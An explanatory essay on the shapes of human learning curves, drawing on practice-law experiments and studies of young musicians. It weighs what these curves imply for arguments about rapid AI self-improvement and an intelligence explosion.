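# Learning curves in human expertise and what they imply for rapid AI improvement

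## What does it mean to ask whether skill grows exponentially?

A learning curve is a graph of performance against practice or time. Psychologists have drawn such curves since at least the 1890s to study how practice turns into skill. Writers on artificial intelligence later used them to argue about how quickly AI might improve. Musicians, mathematicians and writers need many years to become experts, and by most measures they improve more slowly as they advance. Some writers on AI infer that a system able to improve itself would also get better gradually. Others reply that such a system could improve in ways no human learner can. The question is difficult partly because psychologists and writers on AI use the word "exponential" in nearly opposite senses.

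A pianist might start at six and practise every day for fifteen years. By the end of the first year, the child can read simple music and play with both hands. The fifteenth year might go into three or four concert pieces, with improvements in tone and phrasing that a casual listener would miss. Whether year fifteen added less skill than year one depends on the shape of the pianist's learning curve and on what the curve measures. Most people would probably say it added less, but the same pianist may now learn in a week a sonata that was out of reach for the whole first decade, and the small improvements may be the ones that win a competition.

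### Five shapes

Suppose someone could score the pianist's playing from 0 to 100, with P as the score after t years of practice. The simplest curve is a straight line, P = a + bt, where a is the starting score and every year adds the same amount b. Exponential growth follows P = a·e^(kt), where e is the constant 2.718… and k sets the growth rate. Every year then adds the same percentage of the current score, so each year's gain is larger than the last.

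The other shapes need a ceiling, L, which is the best score that practice could ever bring. In an exponential approach to a limit, P = L − (L − a)·e^(−rt), the pianist closes the same fraction of the remaining gap each year, so the yearly gains shrink. Progress also slows under a power law, P = L − (L − a)·(1 + t)^(−r), but there the gap shrinks as a power of the amount of practice, so each halving takes an amount of practice roughly proportional to all the practice before it. An S-curve first speeds up and then slows towards the ceiling. Its most common formula is the logistic, P = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))), where m is the moment of fastest progress.

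The figures below are invented, and serve only to show how the shapes differ.

| Shape | Formula used | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 6t | 6.0 | 30.0 | 60.0 | 90.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Exponential growth | 3·2^(t/3) | 3.8 | 9.5 | 30.2 | 96.0 | 0.8 | 19.8 |
| Exponential approach to a limit | 100·(1 − 0.8^t) | 20.0 | 67.2 | 89.3 | 96.5 | 20.0 | 0.9 |
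| Power law | 100·(1 − (1 + t)^(−0.5)) | 29.3 | 59.2 | 69.8 | 75.0 | 29.3 | 0.8 |
| S-curve | 100 / (1 + e^(−0.6(t − 7.5))) | 2.0 | 18.2 | 81.8 | 98.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Four of the five pianists finish with scores between 90 and 99, so a jury that heard them only at the end could not tell how their skill had grown. Comparing gains in the first and last years can also mislead, because the pianist on the S-curve gains less than a point in each of those years but almost fifteen points in year eight.

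The exponential approach and the power law look alike in the last column but diverge later. Both pianists halve their distance from the ceiling in about three years. The next halving takes about three more years on the exponential approach and twelve on the power law.

*Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) expresses this difference as a "relative learning rate", the current rate of improvement divided by the improvement still possible. This rate is a constant, r, for an exponential approach, but for a power law it is r/N after N trials of practice, so each trial closes a smaller fraction of the remaining gap. One proposed reason is that several learning processes run at once at different speeds, and after the fast ones finish, only the slow ones produce further gains.

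Their formulas look upside down compared with those above because psychologists usually measure response time, which falls with practice. The exponential version is α + β·e^(−rN) and the power version is α + β·N^(−r), where α is the best time a person can reach and β is the extra time that practice can remove. Evans and colleagues add a delay parameter to either version, which produces a mirror-image S-curve with a flat start, a steep drop and a levelling off. The flat start can occur when people first rely on a slow method, such as counting through the alphabet to do sums with letters, and only later remember the answers. Which of these shapes real learners follow is an empirical question that psychologists have argued about for decades.

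### Two meanings of "exponential"

Psychologists who study learning nearly always use "exponential" to describe a curve that slows as it approaches a limit, while AI forecasters nearly always use it to describe one that accelerates. The essay *The Coming Intelligence Explosion*, for instance, cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the length of the tasks AI could complete with 50 per cent accuracy had been doubling every seven months.

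Exponential growth and exponential approach share a name because in both, some quantity changes at a rate proportional to its own size. In exponential growth, that quantity is the skill itself, P, so dP/dt = kP. In exponential approach, it is the remaining gap, G = L − P, where L is the limit of skill, so dG/dt = −rG. Asking whether skill grows exponentially therefore means asking whether the next gain depends on how much skill the learner already has or on how much is left to gain.

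"Accelerating" is also ambiguous. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad separates absolute growth, the size of the change, from relative growth, the percentage change. Exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense, because its percentage rate stays constant. It can also be very slow. At 2 per cent a year, Thorstad points out, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes twenty. Many writers who expect AI to take off therefore have in mind hyperbolic growth, which is steeper and follows a formula such as P = c/(T − t). Its percentage rate keeps rising, and P approaches infinity as t approaches the date T. Thorstad describes a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months and becomes infinite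 at 18.

No real quantity grows exponentially for long, but the early part of an S-curve can easily be mistaken for unlimited growth. Thorstad's example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 model fitted a hyperbola to the trend and predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026. By 2019, the United Nations was projecting that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. A period of fast growth is therefore weak evidence about where the growth will end, whether the learner is a person or a machine.

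### Skill has no natural unit

The scores out of 100 obscured the fact that skill, unlike length, has no agreed unit. Nobody knows what it would mean to play the piano twice as well. We can count wrong notes, ask a jury for marks or time how long a new piece takes to learn, and these measures may produce curves of different shapes.

Log-odds are one alternative to plain percentages. If the pianist gets through a hard passage without a slip half of the time, the odds of success are 1 to 1, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio, which is 0. At a success rate of 90 per cent, the odds are 9 to 1 and the log-odds (using natural logarithms) are about 2.2. At 99 per cent they are 99 to 1 and 4.6, and at 99.9 per cent they are 999 to 1 and 6.9. In percentage points, the steps are 40, 9 and 0.9, so progress seems to slow sharply. In log-odds, the steps are nearly equal. Both descriptions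 are correct. A teacher who counts slips per hundred attempts sees little change in the last step, but for a performer worried about a single slip, the risk falls to a tenth of what it was. If the S-curve in the table represented a success rate, it would be a straight line in log-odds, rising by 0.6 a year.

The same difficulty arises for machines. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) concedes that if his argument for runaway machine intelligence succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore admits only measures that fit what people intuitively mean by far greater intelligence. That is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend heavily on intuition.

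The choice of horizontal axis matters as much as the choice of vertical axis. If the pianist practised for half an hour a day in the first year and five hours a day in the fifteenth, equal gains in the two years would mean that an hour of practice had become only a tenth as effective. Similarly, the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper reports that Thompson and colleagues found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Such progress is a straight line when plotted against the date, as long as hardware keeps improving exponentially, but a flattening curve when plotted against computing power.

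### The intelligence explosion

Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, including its own successors. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by that process. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published in 1965 by the British statistician I. J. Good, is the classic statement of the idea. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

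Chalmers identifies a gap in Good's reasoning. A machine that is better at design than its makers will produce a better machine, but repeating this leads to an intelligence explosion only if the gains do not shrink. Chalmers therefore adds a "proportionality thesis", the assumption that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This might be false. Chalmers imagines a 10 per cent gain that yields only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5, and so on. Over endless generations, these gains would compound to only about 21 per cent, so there would be no explosion even though every machine was better than its maker.

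Brian Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* also describes the contrast in terms of rates, using a stylised model that he goes on to doubt. While people of roughly fixed ability build AI, its intelligence I grows at a constant rate, dI/dt = c, which gives a straight line. Once AI does the building, dI/dt = kI, which gives exponential growth. Tomasik first cautions that, depending on the constants, a slow exponential can lag behind a fast straight line for a long time. In the table above, the pianist with exponential growth is behind the linear one at the end of each of the first fourteen years. The rate also may not be proportional to intelligence, since the problems may get harder as the system gets better.

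Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the question as one about returns on reinvestment and illustrates it with a nuclear chain reaction. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. The corresponding outcomes for AI are a "fizzle", in which each round of self-improvement yields less than the last, a "combustion", in which growth stays roughly exponential as in the world economy, and an "explosion". The example, which Yudkowsky does not offer as a claim that minds behave like uranium, shows how much depends on the time each cycle takes. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes, because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge with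 a delay. If the neutrons that emerge at once had been enough to give the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

### An argument from human learning

Human learners seem to offer a test of this, since they are also minds that get better at things and can use what they gain. The argument against a takeoff is then as follows.

1. Human skill grows gradually, even in people who practise for decades.
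2. People use what they have learned to learn more, and still their skill does not take off.
3. The improvement of AI systems is like human learning in the respects that matter.
4. So a takeoff, in which AI capability shoots up through self-improvement, is unlikely.

The economist Robin Hanson has argued along these lines, and Yudkowsky sets out a case against the comparison. Hanson's argument is an analogy, so its conclusion is only probable even if its premises are true. People who doubt takeoff do not have to rely on it. Thorstad, for example, bases his doubts on the tendency of good ideas in any field to become harder to find, whoever is looking.

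The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which makes human learning a case where the feedback Good described was present but no explosion followed. Without that premise, the argument shows only that people learn slowly, which nobody who expects an intelligence explosion denies.

The argument can go wrong by mistaking the shape of the learning curves. "Gradually" might mean that gains shrink, hold steady, or grow by a small percentage each year, and these meanings support the conclusion to very different degrees. A curve that flattens in percentage points may be straight in log-odds, in which case the apparent slowdown comes from the choice of measure.

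The comparison with AI can also fail because human learning may have only a weak feedback loop. Fifteen years of practice give a pianist better hands, a better ear and better work habits. Only some of this speeds up further learning, and Yudkowsky would add that none of it gives the pianist a larger brain or faster neurons. If little of what people gain improves their ability to learn, then human learning doesn't test self-improvement, and its gradual pace is no evidence about what a strong feedback loop would do.

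The argument can also fail because people and machines may differ. Even if people have such a loop and it is weak, a loop in software might have different returns, or the same returns and a far shorter cycle. Chalmers needs the proportionality thesis to hold only for some class of systems that people can build, not for every mind. The pianist's fifteen years are therefore evidence against an explosion only to the extent that those systems resemble pianists.

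## What shape do learning curves take in experiments?

In the winter of 1895–96, Noble Harter, a graduate student at Indiana University who had worked for many years as a railway telegrapher, was studying how telegraph operators improve with practice. He and the psychologist William Bryan described the skill as a hierarchy of habits in *Studies on the Telegraphic Language* (Bryan and Harter, 1899). An operator learns to hear letters, then whole words, then phrases. Progress was uneven, and Evans and colleagues cite the work as early evidence of plateaus, stretches of practice that bring little improvement. Later psychologists concentrated on a much more regular pattern.

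### The power law of practice

The British psychologist Edward Crossman published the best-known data, from a cigar factory, in 1959. Rosenbaum and Janczyk (2019), in *Who is or was E. R. F. W. Crossman*, went back to his article and doctoral thesis and found that he had studied ten women with different amounts of experience operating cigar-making machines. People now often retell the study as the story of a single cigar roller in Cuba. The more cigars a woman had made, the less time she needed for the next one, and the curve was still falling very slightly beyond ten million cigars.

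That curve compares different workers instead of tracking each one's progress. If slow workers tended to leave the factory, this selection effect would account for part of the veterans' speed. But Crossman found the same pattern in data others had collected on varied tasks, including sorting cards, adding digits, learning mazes, operating a lathe and crossing out every "e" in nonsense French. When he plotted the logarithm of the time against the logarithm of the number of attempts, the points fell close to a straight line.

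A straight line on a log-log graph means a power law, and its slope determines how much practice each improvement requires. With an exponent of 0.3, every tenfold increase in practice halves the time the task takes. After the first attempt, the first halving takes nine more attempts, the second takes ninety and the third takes nine hundred.

In 1981 the computer scientists Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom compared the power law with an exponential approach to a limit in 15 experiments, ranging from motor skills and simple memory decisions to problem solving. The power law fitted better in all 15. According to Evans and colleagues, psychologists then came to treat the "power law of practice" as a law of behaviour, and many built theories of skill around it.

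### Chunking

Newell and Rosenbloom also proposed an explanation, which *Learning by Chunking* (Rosenbloom and Newell, 1982) applied to a task with ten lights and ten buttons. On each trial, some of the lights come on and the person presses the matching buttons. There are 1,023 patterns with at least one light on. In an earlier experiment, improvement with practice on this task had followed a power law over more than 75,000 trials.

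A beginner deals with the lights one by one. After handling two patterns in succession, the learner may store them as one larger pattern, called a chunk. Handling a chunk takes less time than handling its parts, so the trials get shorter. The learner can then combine two chunks into a bigger one. The theory assumes that people form chunks at a constant average rate, so their ability to learn never declines.

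The slowdown comes from the task. Each light is either on or off, so a particular arrangement of two lights turns up on about one trial in four, an arrangement of four lights on about one in 16, and an arrangement of eight on about one in 256. A learner therefore has few chances to learn a large chunk or to use it afterwards.

The savings shrink too. In Rosenbloom and Newell's computer model, a trial takes 13 processing cycles plus 31 for every pattern the learner has to handle. Going from eight patterns to four saves 124 cycles, going from four to two saves 62, and going from two to one saves 31.

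Their simulation of 72,633 trials produced a nearly straight line on the logarithmic graph, as the theory requires, but it used a simplified version of the model. The full model needed so much computation that it completed only nine trials, with five lights. The simulated learner was also far too quick at first. If it stored a chunk at every opportunity, it would master the whole task within about four passes through the patterns, so Rosenbloom and Newell slowed it by hand, giving it a 1 per cent chance of learning each time.

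Chunking bears directly on the argument from human learning because its learner builds on what it already knows, combining small chunks into larger ones. The curve still flattens, because fewer and fewer useful things are left to learn in the task. It is unclear whether a pianist or a mathematician runs short in the same way. Ten lights can form only a limited number of patterns, and it is much less obvious that mathematics has a similar limit.

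Crossman had proposed a simpler mechanism, trial and error. A worker tries slightly different ways of doing the job and keeps whichever is fastest. Better methods become harder to find as the current one improves. In the simplest case, where every attempt is an independent random draw, the chance that attempt n beats all the earlier ones is 1/n, which is 10 per cent on the tenth attempt and 0.1 per cent on the thousandth.

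Rosenbaum and Janczyk simulated 2,000 runs of this kind of search, each with 2,000 trials, and counted how often an improvement came at each point. A power law and an exponential curve each explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in the counts, so even a very good fit is weak evidence of how someone is learning.

### What averaging hides

Newell and Rosenbloom had averaged each data set across people before fitting a curve to it. In 2000, Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort argued that this averaging had produced the power law. They fitted curves separately to each person, and often to each condition or item, in 40 data sets containing 7,910 learning series from 475 people. An exponential approach to a limit fitted better than a power law in most cases. All three later worked on the paper by Evans and colleagues, which recounts their proposal to replace the power law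 with an exponential law.

An invented example shows how averaging can change the shape of a learning curve. Three students are learning the same list of words, and all of them get every word wrong at first. Each session removes half of the fast student's remaining errors, a fifth of the middle student's and a twentieth of the slow student's.

| Sessions completed | Fast student's errors | Middle student's errors | Slow student's errors | Average | Share of average removed by the next session |
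|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 32.8% | 77.4% | 37.8% | 10.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10.7% | 59.9% | 23.6% | 7.3% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 35.8% | 12.3% | 5.5% |
| 40 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.9% | 4.3% | 5.0% |

Each of the three students removes a constant share of their remaining errors, so each follows an exponential curve. But the share removed from the class average falls from 25 per cent to 5 per cent, because the fast student runs out of errors to remove and, after forty sessions, practically all of the class's remaining errors belong to the slow student. A power law also predicts a falling share, so anyone who saw only the average could easily mistake it for a power law.

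With three students, the average eventually settles onto the slow student's exponential. In a large group whose learning rates run all the way down to zero there is always somebody slower, and the average can follow a power law exactly. Murre and Chessa proved this in *Power laws of learning and forgetting* (2011). A student with learning rate μ still makes a fraction e^(−μt) of the original errors after study time t. Suppose that rates in the group follow the density e^(−μ), so that slow learners are common and very fast ones rare. The group's average error is then

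∫₀^∞ e^(−μt) · e^(−μ) dμ = ∫₀^∞ e^(−(1+t)μ) dμ = 1/(1 + t),

which is a power law, although every student in the group is on an exponential curve.

The result doesn't depend much on that spread. The density above is a gamma distribution, and any gamma distribution of learning rates gives an exact power law, (1 + bt)^(−a), where a and b describe the spread of rates. If rates are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, or follow half of a bell curve, the average soon comes close to a power law. It stays exactly exponential only if all the students learn at the same rate. In Murre and Chessa's simulated experiments, a power law fitted a group's average better than an exponential once the group had just a handful of members.

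Looking at one person at a time may not remove the averaging problem. Murre and Chessa point out that some words are easier than others, so a single student's score on a whole list is also an average over fast and slow curves. They show that averaging can create a power law, but acknowledge that other processes might create one too.

Experiments on mirror tracing, one of the oldest tasks in this literature, fit their account well. In this task, people trace a shape with a pencil while seeing their hand only in a mirror. G. S. Snoddy reported in 1926 that errors on the task followed a power law. Rosenbaum and Janczyk report that when another team repeated the task in 2007, an exponential curve fitted the errors of 16 individuals better, but a power law fitted their average better.

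Whether learning curves follow a power law or an exponential matters for the question of self-improvement. A power law would suggest that people's ability to learn gradually declines with practice. Under an exponential, that ability stays the same, and gains shrink only because there is less left to gain. If the exponential is right, the curves flatten mostly because each task has a ceiling, so the flattening would be poor evidence about a learner whose ceiling is far away.

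### Changes of method

Both laws describe a learner who gets steadily better at doing the same thing, but people also change their strategies. In *Strategies in Skill Acquisition*, Anglim (2011) wrote that more than a century of research had not produced a wholly satisfactory account of how completion times fall with practice, and tried to reconcile smooth learning curves with abrupt changes of strategy.

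In mental arithmetic, for example, someone who meets 45 × 27 for the first time has to work it out, but after enough repetitions they remember the answer. In one group of experiments, people had 850 milliseconds to choose between calculating and recalling. They then had about a second to answer if they chose to recall, or up to 18 seconds if they chose to calculate.

The experimenters therefore knew which method people had chosen on every trial. They fitted one curve to all of each person's times, and then separate curves to the calculated and the recalled answers. The separate curves predicted the times better in all 46 comparisons. The evidence for this was much weaker in averages over people. A single power law fitted those almost perfectly, although its small errors followed a systematic pattern in two of the five sets. People also rarely switched from calculating to recalling just once.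 They went back to calculating answers they had already recalled, and switched two or three times per problem on average.

Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, looked for similar breaks in a much larger set of records from Lumosity, a brain-training website whose parent company employed Hardy. In one Lumosity game, players say whether a symbol matches the previous one, and in another they list words that begin with three given letters. Donner and Hardy took the first 500 scores of everyone who had played one of four games at least 500 times, for a total of 25,280 curves from 22,460 people.

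A single power law fitted the average curve for each game almost perfectly. Individual curves most often broke into two or three pieces, each with its own power law. After Donner and Hardy allowed for random variation between games, a single power law explained 86 per cent of the differences in scores, and the broken curves explained 91 per cent.

The player's score dropped at 78 per cent of the breaks, but in more than 80 per cent of cases the new curve overtook the projected old one within 50 games. We would expect this pattern from people who give up a familiar method for a better one they haven't yet mastered. The first piece of the curve typically lasted about 125 games, or two to three months.

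The changes of strategy are inferred, since nobody watched the players make them. On simulated curves, the method for finding breaks reported a break in 18 per cent of those that had none and missed every break in 22 per cent of those that had some. Donner and Hardy also converted the scores to a scale based on rank before fitting the curves, which can bend a smooth curve and make a single power law fit badly. But the conversion can't turn a steady rise into a drop followed by a recovery, so the setbacks are better evidence for a change of strategy than the improved fit is.

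The Lumosity data do little to settle the older dispute between exponential and power-law curves. The breaks in Donner and Hardy's curves mattered far more to the fit than the formula used between them. Exponential pieces explained 90.4 per cent of the variation, and power-law pieces with the same number of parameters explained 90.6 per cent.

Plateaus are harder to find in the laboratory. Evans and colleagues note that they tend to disappear when experimenters allow rests and teach the best strategy at the start, as most experimenters do. Good instruction may therefore be part of the reason laboratory curves are smooth. Telegraph operators in the 1890s had to work out much of their technique alone, as do researchers working on unsolved problems.

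Some slumps may also originate outside the learner. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) describes long practice on a simple assembly task, in which the power law was only a first approximation and the curve contained slumps and breakthroughs. The paper attributes one slump to a mismatch between the person's skill level and the surroundings they worked in.

### Slow starts

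A learning curve can also begin slowly. The power law and the exponential approach don't allow for this, since both put the largest gains at the very beginning, but the delayed exponential that Evans and colleagues proposed has a flat start. They tested it on the experiments that Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort had examined, and on data from the psychologist Timothy Rickard, who had seen sudden speed-ups when people did sums with letters.

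The exponential might have fit better in 2000 because it was more flexible, and a more flexible formula can fit almost anything, including noise. Evans and colleagues therefore scored each curve by how well it should predict new data. They also fitted all the participants in an experiment together, while giving each person a separate curve. The delayed exponential scored best in a clear majority of the tasks.

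Its formula for response time is α + β(τ + 1)/(τ + e^(rN)), where N is the number of trials, α is the best possible time, β is the time that practice can remove, r is the eventual learning rate and τ is the delay. When τ is 0, response time falls exponentially towards α. When τ is larger, the share of the remaining gap between a person's time and α that closes per trial starts at r/(τ + 1) and rises towards r. With a delay of 9 and an r of 0.1, a learner closes about 1 per cent of the remaining gap per trial at first and about 10 per cent eventually. The time saved per trial grows until around trial 22, when a little over half of the original gap is left, and then shrinks.

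Well-controlled experiments show real acceleration in human learning, but its cause is less certain. One account is that people carry out a slow procedure until they can recall the answer before the procedure finishes. Rickard's alternative is that people use either the procedure or memory on any given trial, and use memory on more trials as they practise.

It is hard to tell from a delayed exponential fit whether a learner changed gradually or suddenly. When Evans and colleagues simulated learners who made no progress at first and then switched abruptly to a faster method, the delayed exponential still fit the results well. It fit less well only when the learners occasionally slipped back to the slow method late in practice. A smooth S-shaped fit may therefore hide a sudden change, just as a smooth average may hide differences between learners.

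### Where practice speeds up

In all of the competing curves, the gains from practice eventually shrink, but the curves differ before that point. Learning can accelerate near the start, while people are still finding a workable method, or later, after they switch methods.

A long enough series of new methods could keep progress going, or even speed it up, if each method arrived sooner or raised the ceiling by more than the last. Donner and Hardy's players show little sign of this. Among curves with four pieces, the later pieces had higher ceilings but rose less steeply than the first, and each lasted about as long as the ones before it. But a game that takes about a minute may not offer many better methods to discover, even over 500 rounds.

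Some of the slowing also comes from the choice of measure. Response time can't fall below zero, so a curve measured in seconds must eventually flatten. Suppose someone takes ten seconds to do a sum at first, and their time falls exponentially towards a minimum of one second at a rate of 0.1 per trial. The first ten trials cut the time by 5.7 seconds, the next ten by 2.1 and the ten after that by 0.8. Measured in sums per minute, the same three blocks bring gains of 7.9, 13.1 and 14.4, and the next two bring 10.1 and 5.1. Improvement slows from the first trial when measured in seconds, but accelerates for more than twenty trials when measured in sums per minute.

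Most of the tasks in these experiments take seconds or minutes, have a right answer and leave little room for invention. Even making ten million cigars means repeating one job. Such tasks suit the study of practice because researchers can measure them with a stopwatch, but that also means they resemble only a small part of what experts do. Rosenbaum and Janczyk point out that a violinist who has worked on a slow movement for years isn't trying to play it faster.

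## How do musicians improve?

Psychologists often study musicians to follow one skill from childhood into adulthood, because musicians tend to start young, take lessons for years and remember roughly how much they practised. Measuring how well they play is harder. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, note that judges assess children mainly on technique and adults on interpretation, so the standard changes partway along the learning curve. Researchers mostly have to rely on ranks and dates, such as exam grades, teachers' opinions of who plays best, and the year in which a composer first wrote something outstanding.

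### Graded examinations

Many young musicians in Britain take a series of exams from Grade 1 to Grade 8, and Grade 8 is the minimum for entry to a conservatoire. A nine-year-old and a sixteen-year-old take the same Grade 5 exam, so the grades give a rough scale of skill that doesn't depend on age.

*The role of practice in the development of performing musicians* (Sloboda, Davidson and colleagues, 1996) studied 257 players aged 8 to 18. According to a literature study by Polifonia (2007), a European project on professional music training, 119 of them attended a specialist music school, 30 had failed to get into it, 23 had parents who had only asked about a place, 27 played as one hobby among several, and 58 had given up at least a year earlier. The researchers interviewed every child and at least one parent, and the children filled in a grid with their daily practice in each past year of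 lessons.

For 42 weeks, 94 of the children also kept a diary, with separate entries for set pieces, technical exercises and playing for fun. None of these children were rejected applicants or had given up playing, so the diaries can't be used to check the memories of those who had stopped, which are probably the least reliable in the study.

The specialist pupils had the best grades and had done more formal practice than children who played for pleasure. But Econlib's *Your Big Doubts* (2014) recounts that at each grade, some players had done less than a fifth of the average practice for that grade, and others more than four times the average. A learning curve based on the averages would therefore describe very few of the children.

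Even if the average hours per grade rose steadily, the rise would depend on how examiners spaced the grades as well as on how quickly children learned. Examiners put the grades in order, but nobody has shown that the step from Grade 7 to Grade 8 adds as much skill as the step from Grade 1 to Grade 2. If an exam board added an exam halfway between Grades 7 and 8, the hours per exam at the top would roughly halve, although no child would learn any faster. A board could even space its exams so that each took the same number of hours, which would make the learning curve a straight line.

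The children who take the late exams are also not a fair sample of those who take the early ones. Hallam, Papageorgi and colleagues, in *Relationships between practice, motivation and examination outcomes*, surveyed 2,131 young musicians in England about their latest exam. At Grade 1, 15 per cent had failed and 19 per cent had earned the top result, "highly commended". At Grade 8, only 3 per cent had failed and 58 per cent were highly commended. Weaker players may drop out, or teachers may hold pupils back from the later exams until they are well prepared. If the dropouts tend to be slow learners, the late grades would seem to take less practice than they would for all the children who began.

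Practice time was also a poor guide to results. Highly commended players practised for an average of 308 minutes a week, but players who failed reported 233 minutes, more than the 177 minutes for players who barely passed. The players who failed were the most likely to use ineffective methods, such as playing a piece from beginning to end without stopping, or going back to the start after every mistake.

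### The Berlin violinists

Ericsson and his co-authors argued that earlier researchers had found only a weak link between experience and skill because they had lumped all kinds of experience together. A baseball batter may face only 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, but several hundred in three hours with a dedicated pitcher, who can keep targeting one weakness. Ericsson's team used the term "deliberate practice" for effortful practice like this, which is designed to improve performance and includes feedback on the results. They claimed that how much of it people have done largely explains why some perform better than others, even among experts.

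"The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance" (1993) compared three groups of ten violin students at the Music Academy of West Berlin. Professors had named the first group as students who might become international soloists. The second group were good students from the same department. The third came from the music education department, which had lower entry standards and mostly produced teachers. The students were 23 on average and had started at about eight. They estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since then, and the researchers used the answers to calculate each student's total hours.

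| Group | Hours a week at 13 | Hours a week at 17 | Total hours by 18 | Gain per hour at 17, as a share of that at 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best violinists | 12.2 | 19.2 | 7,410 | 64% |
| Good violinists | 8.8 | 16.8 | 5,301 | 52% |
| Future teachers | 6.2 | 9.1 | 3,420 | 68% |

The last column does not come from the study. If musicians gained the same amount of skill each year while practicing more, they would gain less per hour, as with the pianist whose daily practice grew tenfold. An hour of practice at 17 would then add only about half to two-thirds as much skill as an hour at 13.

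A child who practised as much as the future teachers remembered doing, and who passed one exam grade a year, would spend about 320 hours on the grade taken at 13 and about 470 on the one taken at 17. The hours per grade would rise by almost half, even though each grade would still take a year.

By their early twenties, the two stronger groups were practising alone for 24 hours a week according to their diaries, or 30 by their own estimates. At either rate, the best violinists would go from 7,410 hours at age 18 to roughly 10,000 at 20. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell's *Outliers* popularised the "10,000-hour rule", which holds that this much deliberate practice makes someone an expert. In the Berlin data, 10,000 hours is roughly the best violinists' average at age 20, and the average would have been different at 19 or 22. The data don't show that 10,000 hours is a threshold for expertise.

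### How far to trust the hours

The violinists' diaries recorded about five hours less practice a week than they had just estimated. Many seem to have multiplied the daily amount they aimed for by seven. If the best group had exaggerated every past year in the same proportion, their total at 18 would have been about 6,000 hours instead of 7,410. The curve would still have the same shape, but not if they had exaggerated some years more than others.

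Ericsson and colleagues compared the estimates with diaries that other researchers had collected from award-winning young musicians in Germany. These musicians practised for 13.7 hours a week at age 13 and 15.5 at age 17. Ericsson's team considered these amounts reasonably close to what their best violinists remembered. The overall amounts are similar, but practice rises by 57 per cent between those ages in the violinists' memories and by only 13 per cent in the diaries. If the diary figures are right, a musician who improved by the same amount each year would gain only about 12 per cent less per hour of practice at 17 than at 13. That figure is also uncertain, because the two sets of diaries came from separate studies.

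A bigger problem is that nobody measured how much the violinists improved each year. The closest measurement in the paper is a 1942 test in which J. G. Watkins scored 151 cornet players with one to ten years of practice. Their scores rose with years of practice much as Ericsson and colleagues would predict. But Watkins compared different players at different stages, as Crossman did with cigar makers, so his test has the same weakness if poor players tend to quit.

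One of the Berlin measures has a natural unit, minutes of music. The best violinists estimated that they could play 129 minutes from memory without preparation, the good violinists 79 and the future teachers 42. That is about 17, 15 and 12 minutes for every thousand hours they had practised by age 18. On this measure, the groups that had practised more had also gained more from each hour, the opposite of a flattening curve. The figures are self-reported, compare different people rather than the same people over time, and cover only one part of musicianship. Still, someone who had only these numbers might conclude that violinists learn faster as they advance.

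The team also studied 12 expert pianists and 12 amateurs. By age 18, the experts had practised for about 7,600 hours and the amateurs for about 1,600. In the hardest test, they played sequences of nine notes on an electronic keyboard, with different movements for each hand. Accumulated practice explained 73 per cent of the variation in speed. But the researchers had assumed a power law and converted the hours to logarithms, so that going from 1,000 to 2,000 hours counted as much as going from 5,000 to 10,000. The close fit does little to confirm that assumption, because the two groups were so far apart in both hours and speed that almost any rising curve would have fitted well.

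### A limit on practice

Young musicians can compensate for falling gains per hour by practising more, but only up to a point. Ericsson and colleagues reviewed training studies in which people benefited less from practice beyond two hours a day and hardly at all beyond four. The two stronger groups of violinists averaged 3.5 hours a day, weekends included, in sessions of about 80 minutes. They also slept and napped more than the future teachers.

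In this account, practice creates a feedback loop by building the skill and stamina to practise for longer and on harder material without exhaustion. Children in long-term training programmes start with sessions of 10 to 20 minutes, and over a decade or more the most committed reach several hours a day. Physical limits then stop daily practice time from growing further. From that point on, if each hour of practice brings less improvement than the one before, each year does too.

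A musician's practice schedule could make their progress look steady through adolescence and then slow around age 20, even if the improvement from each hour of practice had been falling smoothly all along.

### The Cleveland replication

Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the violin study in Cleveland with three groups of 13 students. Recruiting them took more than four years. The interviewers did not know which group a student belonged to, and the students did not know there were groups. The Berlin paper mentions no such precautions, so interviewers who expected the best players to have practised most could have unintentionally influenced the answers.

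In Cleveland, the best violinists had practised for an average of 8,224 hours by the age of 18, the good ones for 9,844 and the less accomplished ones for 4,558. The difference between the best and the good violinists could easily be chance, but it was the opposite of what the theory predicts, and most of the best violinists had practised less than the good group's average. Both groups averaged more than 10,000 hours by the age of 20, so reaching that number did not distinguish the best violinists, who were likely soloists, from the good ones.

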